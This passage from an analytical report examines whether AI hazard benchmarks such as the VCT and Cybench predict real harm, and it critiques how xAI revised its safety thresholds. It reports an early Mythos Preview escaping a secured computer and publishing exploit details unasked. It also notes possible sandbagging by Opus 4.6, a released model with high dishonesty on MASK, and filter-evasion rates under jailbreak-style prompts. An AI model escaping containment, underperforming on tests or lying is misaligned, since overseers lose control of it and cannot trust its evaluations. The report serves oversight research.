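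The models' test scores had suggested a larger effect. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their results on ProtocolQA and the VCT, a troubleshooting test on which virologists average 22.1%. Anterola and colleagues list VCT scores of about 35% for Claude Opus 4 and 41% for GPT-5, which participants could use from August, and SecureBio measured 44% for o3. The novices had help from models that outscored virologists on this test, yet they completed the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine.

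Part of the explanation is that experts write the benchmark questions. A VCT question describes the experiment in the right technical terms and includes the details that matter, while a novice may not know which details to include or notice when the answer is wrong. In the cloning task, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and reagents. Participants who relied on the models requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Many VCT questions come with an image, but 40% of the participants with models never uploaded one. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource.

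Claude Opus 4 had also seemed more helpful when people only had to write a protocol. In an Anthropic trial that Anterola and colleagues cite, protocols written with the model's help scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. The two trials used different participants and measures, so 1.82 and 1.4 are not directly comparable. Still, the gain would plausibly shrink when people have to carry out a protocol as well as write it.

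### What the null result leaves open

The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. So few people completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

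A 1.4-fold gain, if real, would raise expected harm by 40%, assuming the number of attempts and the harm from each success stayed the same. The trial's results suggest that mid-2025 models probably did not turn novices into competent virologists, but they are consistent with both no added risk and a doubling of a small risk.

Later models may help more. Anterola and colleagues put GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at about 52% on the VCT. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a 1.97-fold gain, just under the 2-fold increase the company had set as its warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed.

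People are also getting better at using models. The participants had four hours of training, but a determined group could practise for months or add software built for biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. However, the participants did not face some of the hardest parts of a real project. They had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous procedure.

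The trial also can't show whether models with higher scores give more help, because it had no group with a low-scoring model and participants could switch freely among the high-scoring ones. A more direct check would compare three groups: one with the internet only, one with a model well below the threshold, and one with a model well above it. If the two groups with models did equally well, the benchmark would be a poor guide to uplift, even if both did much better than the internet-only group. At 250 people per group, such a trial would need about 750 volunteers.

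### Cybench and a simulated network attack

Testers can measure something closer to real harm in cybersecurity by letting a model attack an imitation of a company's network, called a cyber range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes results on a range called The Last Ones, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. The model starts without any passwords and has to explore a network of about 20 machines, steal credentials, move from one machine to the next, and extract data from a protected database. The tasks in Cybench, by contrast, each test a skill in isolation.

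Models' Cybench scores rose rapidly before any of them finished the range:

| Model | Cybench | Average steps completed on the range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100% | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The range results come from AISI and from Anterola and colleagues. The GPT-4o runs and most of the Opus 4.5 runs had only a tenth of the largest token budget. GPT-4o's Cybench score is from AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026), and the others are from Anthropic's chart of results on 35 of the 40 tasks by Zhang and colleagues. AI World describes the Opus 4.6 result as the share of tasks solved at least once in 30 tries, but it appears to be an average over 30 trials.

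Until Cybench reached its ceiling, it ranked these models in the same order as the range did. This is only mild support for Cybench, because the models were also released in that order, and almost any test on which newer models do better would have ranked them the same way.

Cybench scores are too noisy to separate models of similar strength. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, while *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports 46% for the same model, using a different agent set-up and 35 of the benchmark's tasks. A nine-point difference between two models could therefore come entirely from how testers ran them.

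AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It reports results on AISI's own narrow hacking tasks, which resemble Cybench's, and on the cyber range The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but got only as far as Opus 4.5 on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. A threshold based on narrow tasks would have overstated both models' ability to attack networks. AISI can't tell whether they stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan, and it treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

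Cybench scores can also overstate hacking skill because a model may find the flag without exploiting the intended weakness. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined the records of six models on four sets of hacking challenges. On Cybench, the typical model captured 36% of the flags, and 62% of those captures came from genuine attacks, the lowest share of the four sets. It therefore captured about 22% of all the flags through genuine attacks.

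At the top of its scale, Cybench no longer distinguished between models that differed in important ways. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved every Cybench task. Anthropic then tested whether its models could turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox, with some of its protections removed, into working exploits. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of the flaws, and did so unreliably, while Mythos Preview exploited four. However, the first complete attack on the range may exaggerate the difference between them because, as *How good is Mythos?* points out, Opus 4.6 had already come very close to finishing.

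The range also can't reliably rank models of similar ability when each gets only a few runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 outperformed Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks but completed the range in two runs out of ten, compared with three for Mythos. The Decoder notes that the lead on the capture-the-flag tasks was within the margin of error, and a difference of one run in ten is no stronger evidence. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes later tests in which GPT-5.5 completed three runs and a newer version of Mythos six. Even that gap could be chance, since two models that each complete the attack 45% of the time would differ by three or more runs in about a quarter of ten-run comparisons.

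For a threshold, timing may matter more than ranking. TakeOverBench lists a Cybench score of 35% for Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. A threshold at 30%, the level in xAI's draft, would have flagged it almost eleven months before Anthropic announced the first model to complete the range. That would have been a useful early warning if crossing the threshold led only to further testing, but if it had stopped releases, the company would have held back a series of models that could not carry out the attack.

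The range also lacks the defenders and security software that many real companies have, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A threshold based on the range could therefore also produce false alarms.

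An incident at Anthropic links hacking ability to events outside a test, but not to a particular score. During testing, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and contact the researcher. The model built a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, and sent the message. It then posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. A hacking benchmark might have predicted the escape, but it does not measure whether a model will take actions nobody requested, such as publishing the exploit.

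### Calculating harm from a score

Expected-harm modelling is meant to connect a test result with an amount of damage. It uses the formula from the start of the report, N × P × h, where N is the number of attacks in a year, P is the chance that each succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The benchmark result helps an analyst estimate P, and sometimes N, for attackers who use the model.

Suppose criminals attempt 2,000 break-ins a year at small companies, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is

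2,000 × 0.05 × $1 million = $100 million

Now a new model completes a simulated attack in three runs out of ten. Experts judge that with its help, attempts will rise to 2,500 and the success rate to 8%:

2,500 × 0.08 × $1 million = $200 million

The model adds $100 million a year. That figure depends on the 8% success rate against real companies, which the experts had to estimate from a 30% success rate on an undefended practice network. If they had chosen 6%, the model would add $50 million, and if they had chosen 12%, $200 million.

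Anterola and colleagues apply this method to all cybercrime. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten types of attack, from phishing to national sabotage, and choose values for attempts, success rates and losses that are consistent with it. For each type, they then estimate how many extra attempts a publicly available model would cause and how often those attempts would succeed.

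The range result enters the calculation in two of the ten types. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more with it, and a loss of $4 million from each success. They take the success rate of the extra attempts directly from Mythos Preview's six complete runs out of ten:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

By the same reasoning, theft of company data adds another $6 billion. Across all ten types, the model adds $67.9 billion a year. These parameters are illustrative, as are the multipliers for different forms of release.

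Only $18 billion of the total depends on the range. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion, mostly through phishing, fraud and simple malware. Those amounts depend on assumptions about how criminals would use a model, which neither Cybench nor The Last Ones measures.

The $18 billion estimate is very uncertain. When Anterola and colleagues estimate the success rate of the same kind of attack by multiplying the chances of success in each phase, they get 8.4% instead of 60%, which would cut the estimate to about $2.5 billion. They also apply the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If the success rate of the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts also rose from the assumed 50% to 60%, that would add $20 billion. The calculation leaves out defenders' use of the same models, which would lower the total.

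Anterola and colleagues are most confident in a cruder conclusion, that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds for every baseline in their interval. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so almost any model that helps ordinary criminals a little would add that much. The conclusion may well be right, but it is very little help in deciding which test score should count as dangerous.

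The proposed threshold therefore uses the range itself rather than the dollar amount. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of complete attacks, with a budget of 100 million tokens, is distinguishable from zero. The lower end of a confidence interval must be above zero, which is meant to guard against a lucky run. With the type of interval chosen, however, one success is always enough, so the precaution has no effect. The test can also easily miss a capable model. If a model completes the attack 10% of the time, it has about a 35% chance of failing all of ten runs and escaping the threshold.

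Anterola and colleagues did not calculate a total for biology. Investigators have records of many computer break-ins, so data can eventually contradict a bad estimate of P for cybercrime. But there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so N is close to zero, P is unobserved and h is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate the chance of success at each stage, but nobody can check their estimates against real attacks.

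The available tests don't show whether a score predicts real-world harm. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that leading models had not yet mastered, that several companies had validated, and that covered a whole attack, but found none. Benchmarks such as the VCT mostly measure knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, while the stages that probably stop most attackers are physical. A trial by RAND, a research organisation, compared whole attack plans made with and without a model and found no significant difference in their viability, but it gave no estimates for separate stages.

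Even the structure of the calculation is in dispute. The four-stage example at the beginning of the report treated each stage as a single hurdle, but attackers may have several routes through a stage. With three independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Treating the stage as a single route would understate the risk by a factor of almost three. Hong and colleagues' estimate of a 1.4-fold increase could be used for some of the laboratory stages, but its interval ranges from a reduction in risk to a 2.6-fold increase.

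### When a low score rules danger out

Defenders of benchmark thresholds can accept nearly all of this criticism and still use the thresholds, because a low score may rule out danger even if a high score is weak evidence of it.

A low score can be more informative than a high one. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could give dangerous help. It believes that a dangerous model would score above the threshold 95% of the time, while a harmless one would do so 60% of the time because the test is fairly easy. A high score would then raise the probability of danger only from 20% to 28%, while a low score would reduce it to 3%.

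This depends almost entirely on dangerous models scoring above the threshold 95% of the time. If poor prompting or hidden refusals lowered that rate to 70%, a low score would leave the probability that a model is dangerous at 16%, barely below the starting figure. A rule-out test therefore has to catch nearly every dangerous model, though it can be useful despite many false alarms.

A test must measure a skill that an attacker needs from the model. The range results fit this requirement reasonably well for autonomous network attacks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did better on narrow tasks than on the range, and none of the models in these comparisons did the reverse. A model that completed the range despite a poor Cybench score would undermine the argument.

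A hacking score doesn't measure the risk of harms that don't require hacking. In Anterola and colleagues' calculation, most of the added damage comes from crimes such as phishing, for which a model needs to write convincing messages. A developer can use a low Cybench score to argue that its model won't break into networks by itself, but not that the model adds little to cybercrime.

In biology, the requirement is harder to check. A model that does badly on a troubleshooting test could still help a novice start a long procedure, even though guiding the novice through it seems to require troubleshooting. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants who had models were more likely to start tasks. Five participants completed the core tasks without any model, so a low score can at most show that the model adds little to what such people could already do.

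The tester also needs to rule out mundane reasons for a low score. When Anthropic rechecked its Cybench results, it found that the grading software had marked some correct answers wrong. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* notes that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, sometimes gave general advice about a challenge instead of attempting it. This may help explain why the model solved none of the hard Cybench tasks.

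A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability should also expire after a set time. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, the model failed to complete a second cyber range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not prove the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network. A newer version of the model soon completed Cooling Tower in three out of ten runs.

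## Revising thresholds once models pass them

When xAI published its example thresholds in February 2025, leading models had already passed most of them. Once models pass a threshold, a developer can add safeguards, raise the threshold, change the test, or measure the safeguards instead of the model's ability. Over the next sixteen months, xAI replaced its example scores on six tests with a limit on how often a model answers restricted questions, and then adopted a framework with no numerical threshold for misuse.

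### Four versions of xAI's framework

| Version | Hazard benchmarks named | Numerical criterion for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | WMDP, LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench, VCT, Cybench | Example scores on six tests, for future models only |
| August 2025 | WMDP, BioLP-bench, VCT, Cybench | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries |
| December 2025 | The same four | The same |
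| June 2026 | None | None |

In the draft, xAI promised an updated version within three months, but its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) came out after about six, on 20 August. xAI still listed four of the tests as measures of what its models could do, but no longer attached scores to them. It dropped LAB-Bench from the list, though it continued to report ProtocolQA results. The new criterion used a private set of benign and restricted questions that xAI had developed with SecureBio. To be fit for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

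xAI dropped the draft's thresholds for hacking and did not replace them. It relied on its basic refusal policy because outside testers had found its models weaker than a human professional at chaining exploits. It did not specify how much a model would have to improve before that policy was no longer enough.

xAI revised the document again on 30 December, two days before California's law took effect. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company adopted the statute's definition of catastrophic risk but kept the same four tests and the limit of 1 in 20. It copied the list of tests so directly that a footnote from the August version now interrupts the description of BioLP-bench. It also repeated, word for word, its plan to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks.

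The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and contained no such thresholds. xAI also removed the limit of 1 in 20 and the names of the hazard benchmarks. The company says it reviews "risk tiers", applies "appropriate safety margins" and considers expert testing when it judges whether a model has reached a threshold, but doesn't define the tiers, margins or thresholds. xAI took much of its terminology from the European Code of Practice, under which tiers should be measurable.

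xAI now writes that frontier models with suitable software can already give hackers "meaningful uplift" in finding targets and developing exploits. Ten months earlier, it had stressed that its own models were weaker at hacking than professionals. It dropped its numerical thresholds over the same period, even as it came to describe the danger as more serious.

No later version seems to have replaced the June one. The company, which now also does business as SpaceXAI, still cited it in its August *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Other companies' frameworks have similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approach, but that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and independent audits.

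### Grok's scores beside the example thresholds

xAI went on publishing scores on most of the original tests. The next table compares them with the February 2025 examples. A dash means that the company's cards give no score.

| Test | Example threshold | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 60% | 61% | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 87% | 87% | 91% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
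| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | 50% | 76% | 79% | 79% | – | – |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 47% | 37% | – | – | – |
| Cybench | 30% | 43% | 39% | 53% | – | – |
| WMDP-Cyber | 50% | 79% | 84% | 91% | 83.2% | 90.1% |

Every published score exceeds the example threshold, the VCT scores by a factor of about four. This doesn't mean that xAI broke a rule, because the examples were never binding and xAI meant them for models with safeguards, which it removed for these tests. The scores measure the models' knowledge, and hence how much the safeguards have to block.

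The version tested differs from card to card. For Grok 4, the table uses the model that xAI sells to developers. xAI also tested the version on its website, which scored 71% on the VCT, 11 points higher. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results for the configuration that reasons before it answers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports hazard scores for a single agent but not for the team of agents that users can also run.

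Grok 4.6 has a similar gap. SpaceXAI reports results for several engineering tests at both "high" and "xhigh" reasoning effort, and on one circuit design test the extra effort raised the score from 53% to 60%. Where the card specifies an effort level for the biology and hacking tests, it is the lower setting, "high". Those scores may therefore understate the model's ability, which matters if the company wants to use them to rule out a danger.

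xAI reported a VCT score of 60% for Grok 4 in 2025, but 55% when it listed the same model beside Grok 4.20 in April 2026. The scores probably differ because the questions did. The 2025 model cards used only the questions without images, and the 2026 card doesn't mention that restriction. If so, most of the apparent drop from Grok 4's original 60% to Grok 4.20's 54% comes from the change in questions.

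xAI stopped reporting BioLP-bench results in its model cards after Grok 4.1 scored 37%, ten points below Grok 4 and just under the expert average. The company's framework still named the test when Grok 4.20 came out. xAI may have run it without publishing the result, but outsiders could no longer see results from the only protocol test on which a recent Grok model had scored below the experts.

Companies can also overlook a reference score that their model has passed. On CloningScenarios, a LAB-Bench category about planning genetic experiments, Grok 4.1 scored 46% and human experts scored 60%, so xAI correctly wrote that the model was worse than the experts. Grok 4.20 scored 67%, but xAI still describes it as worse than the human baseline, a few lines below a table that shows the opposite. The sentence was probably left over from the earlier model card.

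### Below a threshold that nobody has published

The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the model's hazardous knowledge as "sub-threshold". The card for SpaceXAI's newest model, Grok 4.6, states that the company's June framework defines safety thresholds and that the model is below them. However, the published framework contains no numerical thresholds.

The scores set a lower limit on any numerical thresholds. SpaceXAI treats the VCT as a test for its safety threshold, so if the VCT has its own threshold, that threshold must be above 67.4%, more than three times the average virologist's score. A threshold for WMDP-Bio would have to be above Grok 4.5's score of 90.9%. The company might instead combine several tests or describe its threshold in words, but then readers cannot tell what "below" means.

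SpaceXAI takes the results as a sign of "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". A trained virologist may gain little from a model that troubleshoots better than the average virologist, because the virologist already has most of the skill. But most frameworks are more concerned with novices, who in principle have much more to gain, and a finding about trained people does not show how much the model would help them.

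### A numerical limit that a released model failed

xAI's August 2025 framework contained one other number, which shows what can happen when a model crosses a public threshold. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, xAI would deploy only models that lied on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, the honesty test.

About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company argued that the risk was low because the model had weaker hazardous abilities than Grok 4 and few people would use it as a general assistant. These may be good reasons to worry less, but the framework had no exception for weak or programming models. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) bases its claims about hazardous ability on a near-release version of the model, while the honesty result comes from the final version.

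Grok 4.1 met the limit in November with a rate of 49%. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the result barely distinguishes the model from one that fails. Grok 4.20 scored 27% on a modified version of the test.

For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI stopped counting an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. Its lie rate was 0.67%. By then the company had removed the limit of one in two from its framework and tracked the rate as an indicator, not as a pass or fail. The marking change is sensible, since playing a role is different from deceiving someone. But none of the model cards gives one model's score under both marking schemes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in the rate came from a more honest model.

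### The case for measuring safeguards

xAI had a good reason to stop using capability scores as its criterion in August 2025. Grok 4 was above every example threshold with its safeguards off. Once a model has the knowledge, another test of the same knowledge adds little, and what matters is whether users can get it.

The old thresholds were badly suited to that question. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model with Grok 4's knowledge could meet the WMDP-Bio threshold by refusing a random quarter of the questions. It would have to refuse three quarters of the questions in the VCT and about a third of those in ProtocolQA, which covers ordinary laboratory work. Meeting the thresholds this way would have made the model less useful to biologists while leaving most WMDP-Bio answers available.

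A limit of 1 in 20 applies only to questions the company wants the model to decline, and the model must decline more than 95% of them. In this respect, the new criterion is stricter than the old one and harms legitimate research less.

Its main weakness is that xAI never specified whether the limit holds when users try to get around it. The results for Grok 4.1 show how much this matters. That model had a filter in front of it to block restricted questions, and xAI reports the share that the filter missed:

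| Type of question | Asked plainly | With instructions meant to mislead the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology | 3% | 20% |
| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 12% |

If the filter were the only safeguard, the model would meet the limit for plain questions but far exceed it under attack. The model can still refuse a question that gets past the filter. If it refused nine in ten of those, users would get answers to only 2% of the restricted biology questions, even with the misleading instructions. But xAI doesn't publish a combined rate for the filter and the model's refusals, and an attack that defeats the filter may also work on the model.

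An average rate is also a poor guide to what a persistent user can obtain. If each rephrasing of a question has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed about 64% of the time. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because the model may refuse every version of a question it classifies as dangerous, and a single jailbreak that works on every question makes the average almost irrelevant. A company needs testers who look for such a jailbreak, and a way to detect and block new ones after release.

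Refusal rates are also easy to measure wrongly. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier model cards had reported refusals for English prompts only, although the test set covered six languages. It had reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of a broad set of harmful requests. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7%. xAI warns against comparing the two figures. This test set is not the one used for the 1-in-20 limit, but a similar mistake there could make a model that exceeds the limit appear to meet it.

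The choice of attacks matters as well. The rate of harmful answers under SpaceXAI's own collection of jailbreaks fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6, but the rate on StrongREJECT, a public test, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. A company that could choose its measure after seeing the results could report that the newer model was either better or worse at resisting attacks.

The argument for measuring safeguards supports replacing a capability score with a limit on dangerous answers, but it doesn't justify the June 2026 version of xAI's framework, which removed that limit too. xAI still publishes refusal rates, and Grok 4.6's are mostly low, but readers no longer know what rate would stop a release.

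### Where the original tests stand in 2026

A rule-out threshold stops being useful once every serious new model exceeds it. This can happen long before the test is saturated, which is when leading models score so close to the top of the scale that the test no longer separates them.

| Test | Human reference score | A high score from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 60.5% | 91% (Grok 4.20) |
| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | 79% | 79% (Grok 4.20) |
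| VCT | 22.1% | 67.4% (Grok 4.6) |
| Cybench | None | 100% (Claude Opus 4.6, on 35 of the 40 tasks) |

Cybench is saturated by any definition, since Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved every task that Anthropic ran, even though their results differed on a simulated network. WMDP-Bio is close to saturated. Grok 4.6 scored 0.9 points lower than Grok 4.5, a difference about the size of the sampling error, although SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.6 as its most capable model. Some of the remaining 9% of questions may be faulty, in which case no model will reach 100%.

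Models still score below the maximum on the VCT, so it can still distinguish between them. If the testers used the same format, its scores can show that Grok 4.6 knows more virology than GPT-5.5, which scored about 52% according to Anterola and colleagues. But the scores cannot support a claim that either model falls short of a virologist, so the test now measures progress among models that have all outscored the experts.

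ProtocolQA results are harder to interpret because the format changed again. SpaceXAI now uses an open-ended version, on which Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% and Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%. The median expert scored 42% on OpenAI's own open-ended version, but the two tests may not be comparable. OpenAI asked how to fix the protocol, while SpaceXAI asks for its most important mistake. The Grok models also do as well without answer options as they did with them, which is odd because removing the options made the test much harder for people. SpaceXAI's marking may be more lenient than OpenAI's.

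### The tests that replaced them

For hacking, SpaceXAI has switched from Cybench to CyberGym, in which an agent reproduces crashes caused by known flaws in software and builds working exploits. The change brings the test closer to real attacks, because the flaws come from actual programs and not from a competition. But the leading models are already bunched together:

| Model | CyberGym, as listed with Grok 4.5 | CyberGym, as listed with Grok 4.6 |
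|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 81.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | – | 79.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 78.1% |

SpaceXAI took its rivals' scores from their own system cards where it could. GPT-5.5 scored eight points higher on the second list than on the first, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores on the second list. GPT-5.5 would have been below an 80% threshold on the first list but reached it on the second, while Grok 4.5 would have reached it on the first but not on the second. CyberGym replaced a saturated test and may soon be saturated too.

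Scores on CVE-Bench have more room to rise. The model has to exploit known weaknesses in copies of real web applications, and Grok 4.6 scored 39.8%, up from 35.2% for Grok 4.5. AISI's cyber ranges test a whole attack, but each run costs more and few ranges exist.

Among the newer biology tests, BixBench covers the analysis of biological data. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both scored 93.8% on it, so future models have little room to improve. SpaceXAI also uses a private companion to the VCT, on which Grok 4.6 scored 47.8%. This test combines questions a model should refuse and questions it should answer into a single accuracy score. As with Shanghai AI Lab's composite, a rise of a few points could therefore come from better safeguards or more knowledge.

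Another private set, BioUseBench, contains non-malicious questions whose answers someone could use in a dangerous project. Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most sensitive ones, up from 83.3%. Private questions are less likely to leak into training data and can cover more sensitive material, but outsiders cannot rerun the test.

Outside tests can make up for part of this. LatchBio, a biology software company, gave Grok 4.6 disguised dangerous requests along with routine research tasks. The latest version of the model did better than any other LatchBio had tested, and much better than the versions it had tested earlier. Because a company can quickly strengthen or weaken a model's safeguards after release, the result depends on the test date as well as the model's name.

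LatchBio's ranking uses a weighted sum of dangerous requests refused and routine work completed, so it depends on how much each kind of error counts. SpaceXAI considers refusing routine biology a risk "equally serious" to helping a malicious user, because refusals could slow the detection of outbreaks. Giving both errors the same weight is defensible for everyday questions, but much harder to defend for the few requests that might contribute to a pandemic.

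### When a change is more than a loosening

**Applying the safeguards** is the response the threshold was meant to trigger. The company keeps the threshold, accepts that its model has crossed it, and adds the protection it promised. This is a real response only if the company specified the protection beforehand and tests whether it works. Nearly all later models will also be above the threshold, so it can't show which of them need stronger protection. The company therefore needs another threshold at a higher level of danger, and should set it before a model reaches that level.

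Raising a threshold is justified if new evidence shows that the old one was too cautious. The laboratory trial with 153 novices is such evidence, since models that scored roughly 35% to 44% on the VCT gave participants no clear advantage on the core tasks. A company could cite the trial to raise a VCT threshold from 15% to perhaps 35%, though even that is open to doubt because the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The company couldn't cite it for a threshold above 67%, because no participant had a model that strong.

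The weakest reason for raising a threshold is that a new model has exceeded it. A company could show good faith by stating what evidence would make it lower the threshold, such as a trial in which novices do much better with help from a model the company had cleared.

Once models saturate a test, the company has to replace it. To carry the old standard over, it has to run both tests on some of the same models. Suppose its threshold on the old test was 50%, and three models that scored near 50% on that test score between 10% and 14% on the new one. The equivalent threshold on the new test is then about 12%. Keeping the threshold at 50% would make the standard much looser.

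SpaceXAI's cards don't allow this translation for hacking because they report a Cybench score but no CyberGym score for Grok 4.20, and the reverse for Grok 4.5. Running Cybench, the older test, on Grok 4.5 would have taken little effort and given outsiders a link between the two tests. All five models have WMDP scores, but the biology scores no longer separate the two newest.

**Switching to a safeguard measure** makes sense when the company accepts that its model has the dangerous knowledge. The measure should include determined attempts to defeat the safeguards, and outsiders should be able to test it. The acceptable answer rate should also depend on the model's ability. A rate of 1 in 20 may be adequate for a model that gives a novice little more than a textbook does, but far too high for one that could guide the novice through a whole project. The company therefore has to keep measuring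 capability even though it no longer uses the score to clear the model.

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals, so a company that relies on safeguards also needs strong protection against theft of the weights. It can't rely on safeguards for a model whose weights it publishes.

### Rules for making the change

METR lists an update procedure among the common elements of safety frameworks. Under its template for trailing developers, a named committee reviews and approves any change at least two weeks before the company adopts it. The company publishes the new version on the day of adoption, keeps a changelog, and links to earlier versions. The same process covers new benchmarks and changed scores. The company must also publicly justify each change to its early-warning scores. An outside organisation audits its compliance with the whole policy every year.

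A record of this kind would have shown readers in one place that xAI dropped LAB-Bench in August 2025 and the 1-in-20 limit in June 2026, and why. The June framework gives an effective date but doesn't list changes, so readers have to find the old documents and compare them line by line. SpaceXAI already keeps a changelog for Grok 4.6's model card, where it recorded corrections to four sets of results within a week of release.

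METR's two-week period is for internal review and gives the public no advance notice. A company can still change a threshold after seeing a model's results, as long as the launch is more than two weeks away. A stricter rule would hold each model to the thresholds in force when its tests began. If the company believes the old threshold is mistaken and wants to release the model anyway, it could publish the score, acknowledge that the model crossed the threshold, and defend the exception publicly. Grok Code Fast 1 would have needed such an exception for its honesty score.
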